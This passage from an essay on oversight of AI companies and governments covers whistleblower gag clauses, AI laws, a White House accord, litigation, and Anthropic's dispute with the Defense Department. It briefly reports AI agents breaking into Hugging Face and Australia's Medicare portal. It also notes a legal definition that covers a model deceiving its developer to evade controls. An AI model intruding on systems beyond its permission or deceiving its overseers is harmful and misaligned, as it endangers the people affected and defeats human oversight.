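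Hilton's agreement also forbade him to reveal that it existed. A director could have taken the lack of complaints from former employees as a good sign, without knowing that the company had made silence a condition of keeping their shares.

Publicity changed this practice at OpenAI, and a similar one at Anthropic, faster than any internal check had. When the news outlet Vox revealed OpenAI's practice in May 2024, Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. He apologized and said of the clause, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." OpenAI then released most former employees from the agreements. Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it was removing them.

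Permission to criticize a company after leaving doesn't protect someone who still works there. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, but he sent his memo to the three independent directors in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. One section accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" against Murati after she gave him critical feedback. That allegation rested on material from Murati and may have been wrong. Even so, two of the company's most senior people apparently thought complaining about Altman was risky, and a junior engineer would have had much more reason to worry.

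The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy promised staff an anonymous way to report violations to the officer in charge of the policy, and a way to reach the board if the complaint was about that officer. A complaint about the chief executive also has to reach someone he can't dismiss. At OpenAI that could be Kolter, whose committee could question the employee directly and halt a release while it investigated. At Anthropic it could be a trustee, who could replace directors but might hear about the problem only after the model was released.

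## Whether governments check AI leaders, and who checks governments

An employee who trusts nobody at their AI company can complain to a public authority, and some authorities can act fast. In March 2023, Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day and restored it four weeks later, after giving users more information and a way to keep their data out of training.

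A privacy law that predated ChatGPT let the regulator stop the service first and argue about it afterwards. Most laws written specifically for AI are weaker.

### Laws written for AI

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. The European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, test the model itself, and order the company to change, restrict or withdraw it. But the Act mostly applies once a company offers a model in the EU. The Commission's powers are less clear over models that are still in training or that a company uses only internally, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

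California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it can compel | When it starts |
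|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Documents, testing, changes or withdrawal, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue (or €15 million, if higher) | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | The largest developers | Published safety plans and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
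| New York's RAISE Act | The largest developers | Much the same, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Nothing | Signed in September 2026 |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's $1 million fine would equal about ten minutes of revenue.

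What a reporting law covers also depends on how it defines an incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception indicates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agent injured nobody when it broke into Australia's Medicare portal, so the company might not have had to report a similar break-in at a Californian agency.

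Two other California bills dealt with who checks AI, but neither would have let the state stop a release. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state.

So far, these laws have most clearly affected the documents that companies produce. One such document, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, could later help a regulator show that the company broke its commitments. But there is no well-known case in which the AI Act or SB 53 has made a company delay or withdraw a model, and the RAISE Act hasn't taken effect.

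Older laws have changed more decisions. Italy applied privacy law to OpenAI. The attorneys general of Delaware and California used charity law to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in charge of the business. In both cases OpenAI needed something from the authorities, access to the Italian market in the first and acceptance of its restructuring in the second.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, is also investigating the leading AI companies. It can compel them to hand over documents, and it can sue a company that breaks a public promise. But an investigation can take years and end without action. The FTC's independence is in doubt because Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in 2025.

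### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". On the same day, Trump told federal officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord's name therefore doesn't mean that the companies have built AI far more capable than people.

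National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out the four layers of control in the one-page Accord. A company monitors its models during training and use. An internal team makes sure that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the whole system, and an independent committee of the board oversees the auditors' reports.

The Accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, and no agency supervises compliance. Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord also doesn't name the auditors or specify in detail what they must test.

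On December 3, nine weeks after the signing of the Accord, the companies and the White House agreed on a timetable. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

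The Accord adds little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have board safety committees and had promised to admit outside evaluators. It could add more at Meta, although Zuckerberg can replace any director who serves on such a committee.

Each company will also choose and presumably pay its own auditor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, published two weeks before the Accord, noted that AI companies have often paid the groups that review them and hired away their staff with better pay. It proposed that companies fund evaluators through a separate nonprofit, and that Congress authorize a self-regulatory organization with the power to certify evaluators and enforce standards. Giving the Accord legal force would matter more than another meeting about dates, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the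 White House has considered doing so.

### What a lawsuit can do

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the most prominent attempt to hold AI leaders to their promises in court. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. OpenAI said that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he couldn't control it. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to decide that he had sued too late, according to the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

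Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he was too late when he did so in 2024. Its finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims the same day, May 18. Nobody ruled on whether the claims were true (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

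The public still learned a lot from the lawsuit. Before an American trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. The case made Sutskever's deposition and many private messages public, and Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. OpenAI's directors or a regulator could use this material.

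But the public can't rely on such a case. Musk could afford years of litigation against a rival, which fits Madison's idea of setting one ambitious man against another. A less wealthy plaintiff might have settled, and many of the documents would then have stayed private. A court also rules only on the legal claims before it, and none of the claims in this case was about whether Altman was fit to run OpenAI.

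### Personal liability for executives

The AI laws fine companies, not the people who run them. Tsetis (2026) argues in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that a company can treat a fine as a business expense while its leaders stand to make billions from a risky decision. He co-founded a company that sells hair growth supplements, and says his own legal exposure kept him awake and made him look for dangers that weren't on any checklist. He has invested in both Anthropic and xAI, so he isn't hostile to the industry.

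Tsetis wants consequences for leaders who knowingly release a seriously dangerous system, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

American food and drug law shows how far such liability can go. In 1975, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain that had kept food in a warehouse with rats. Park said he had left the problem to his staff, but he had the authority to fix it. His fine was only $250, but the penalties for knowing misconduct can be far heavier. In 2015, a judge sentenced Stewart Parnell, who ran a peanut company, to 28 years in prison for shipping food that he knew might be contaminated.

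A threat of prison could restrain the ruthless Carla where a fine on her company would not. It would affect the well-meaning Ben only if the law also punished carelessness. If the law punishes executives only for problems they knew about, a cunning one will tell her staff not to send her bad news.

One remedy is to make the chief executive sign each safety report. A 2002 law requires American executives to certify their companies' financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. But an executive who signs can still claim not to have known that the report was false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under that law, said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

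Liability for harm also works badly when the harm is rare and enormous. Suppose a launch has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion. An executive worth $20 billion has an expected loss of at most $20 million, or 2 percent of the expected damage, because he can't lose more than he has. This is a reason to penalize what the executive does before the launch, such as hiding a failed test, instead of waiting for a disaster.

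There are three other objections. First, an executive who fears prison may report fewer accidents, although the law could protect prompt and honest reports, as aviation regulators do. Second, careful people may turn down the job and leave it to people who don't worry about consequences. Third, whoever controls the prosecutors could use the law against executives who criticize the government. That objection is more serious in a country whose leaders have already tried to punish an AI company.

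### A president as the guardrail

In September 2026, Trump rejected calls for AI guardrails and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. To rely on that guardrail, even someone who thinks Trump is both would have to trust that every later president will be too, which is the kind of trust Hume warned against.

Trump hasn't rejected every form of oversight. In June he set up a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models before release, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all welcomed, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Council on Foreign Relations complained that the White House had disclosed so little about the process that outsiders couldn't judge whether it was rigorous or fair.

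On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI. It will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be by February 1, 2027. The force may give the president better information, but it can't check him, because he can dismiss its leader.

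Prosecutors may have to notify a Justice Department task force before they open an investigation or bring charges in a case involving AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This could keep offices from duplicating work, but it could also give senior officials an early chance to protect a friendly company or pursue an unfriendly one.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

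Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, is the best test so far of whether anyone can restrain the government over AI. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that prohibited, among other things, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

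Amodei argued that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing laws don't address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to carry out lethal attacks without human control. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The restrictions were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them or to see how the department used Claude.

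Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over the military. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

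At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, Trump posted that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and called the company "radical left" and "woke". Hegseth then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people can't inspect. Its remaining reason for the ban was that it couldn't trust the company. The judge noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic right after the ban, which didn't suggest a real fear of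 sabotage.

A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label, two to one. The majority held that the second law, which is broader, covers a supplier whose product might fail the military, even if the supplier means no harm. Claude had refused some requests at another government agency, and Anthropic had said that one possible military operation would break its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this law, like the first, required a hostile motive.

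The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws, but the courts also disagreed about motive. The California judge found that the government was retaliating against a critic. The majority in Washington thought the government was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to the company's public statements, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also accepted that the department had skipped steps the law required, but called the error harmless.

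Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, with support from seventeen former national security officials who served under presidents of both parties. They say the department decided first and found its reasons later, and that the ruling lets any administration punish "any company that falls out of favor" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court has overturned rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026) thinks it will probably rehear this one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

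The department has a good argument about who should decide. Voters can't remove Amodei, and a chief executive who can overrule the military has the kind of private power that critics of AI companies worry about. But the department could have solved that problem by buying from another supplier. It is harder to see why it also needed to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

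Congress, rather than either side, could have the final say on surveillance. "All lawful uses" permits whatever Congress hasn't prohibited, and a law on AI surveillance or autonomous weapons would bind the department whichever company it used.

### Restraining or removing an unfit official

A law like that needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress. The other ways to restrain or remove an American president are also slow, or need the support of people who are usually loyal to him.

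| Method | Who must agree | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Court order | A judge, and usually the judges on appeal | Weeks for an emergency order, months or years for a final one |
| New law | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of both houses | Usually months or years |
| Impeachment | A majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate | Weeks at the fastest |
| 25th Amendment | The vice president and most of the cabinet, plus two-thirds of both houses if the president objects | Immediate at first, then up to about three weeks |
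| Election | The voters | Every four years |

The Senate has never removed a president. The fastest impeachment, Trump's second in 2021, took 31 days from the House's vote to his acquittal, which came after his term had ended. Any 34 of the 100 senators can block a conviction. The 25th Amendment allows a faster transfer of power, but it was meant for presidents who can't do the job, and it depends on a vice president and cabinet whom the president chose. Neither method works well against a president who is careless about AI but popular with his party.

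Courts can act sooner, though Anthropic's case shows their limits. The California court temporarily blocked the government's measures in late March, about a month after Trump's post. The Washington court took four weeks to refuse a similar request. Both decisions took weeks, whereas the July break-in at Hugging Face lasted a weekend. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Washington court described the harm to Anthropic as financial and limited to one company, and didn't want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. Judges are likely to defer whenever a president says that national security is at stake.

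Federalism, the division of power between the national government and the states, lets California and New York regulate AI companies when Washington won't. But a state can't tell the Pentagon how to use AI, and Congress can override state laws. The White House (2026) has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws. Supporters can fairly say that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules. But if Congress removed the state laws without passing strong federal ones, AI leaders would face fewer checks than they do today.

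Elections are the only one of these methods that doesn't need other officials to agree. They are an imprecise check on AI policy, because people also vote on the economy, immigration and much else. Voters can't punish Trump himself, who has won the presidency twice and can't run again, but they can punish his party. That gives its members of Congress a reason to oppose an unpopular decision about AI.

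Parliamentary systems can remove a leader faster. In July 2022, more than 50 ministers and aides resigned from Boris Johnson's government in Britain within about two days, acting together as the officials who defied Kapp had. Johnson announced that he would step down.

### China

The Chinese government can restrain a company head more quickly than any Western government. In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before trading was due to start. The risks in Ant's lending business were a real concern, but the timing suggested that the speech mattered too.

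Anthropic could take the American government to court and win part of its case. Ma had no comparable remedy, because the Communist Party controls China's courts. Nobody outside the party can remove Xi Jinping, and China abolished its two-term limit for presidents in 2018. China's rules may prevent some reckless releases by companies, but they offer little protection against a reckless decision by Xi.

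### The case against more public control

Some people accept the criticisms of AI company heads but still oppose giving governments more power over them. Althaus and Baumann's examples of malevolent leaders were dictators, not chief executives. Legislators and ministers usually know less about AI than the people they would be regulating. Companies also compete, so a customer or employee who dislikes one can go to another, but a government can give the same bad order to all of them.

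Governments have mixed motives, too. The American government decides how strictly to regulate AI companies, but it also buys AI from them for its military and wants to stay ahead of China. Because officials may depend on a company's model, they may not want to learn that it is dangerous.

The force of these objections depends on what kind of power a government gets. Suppose a chief executive would approve 10% of dangerous models, a less informed official would approve 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the official simply replaces the chief executive, twice as many dangerous models get through. If both must approve a release, only 2% do. If either can order a release alone, 28% do. So even a poorly informed official can make the public safer if his only power is to block releases.

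He would also block some safe models, delaying their benefits to patients or businesses. He might veto a critic's model and approve a friend's. To limit that danger, the law could require him to explain each decision in writing before it takes effect, and let the company appeal to a judge he can't dismiss. Anthropic could go to such judges, but the four-page memorandum justifying its treatment came after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions, and nine months later the company was still in court.
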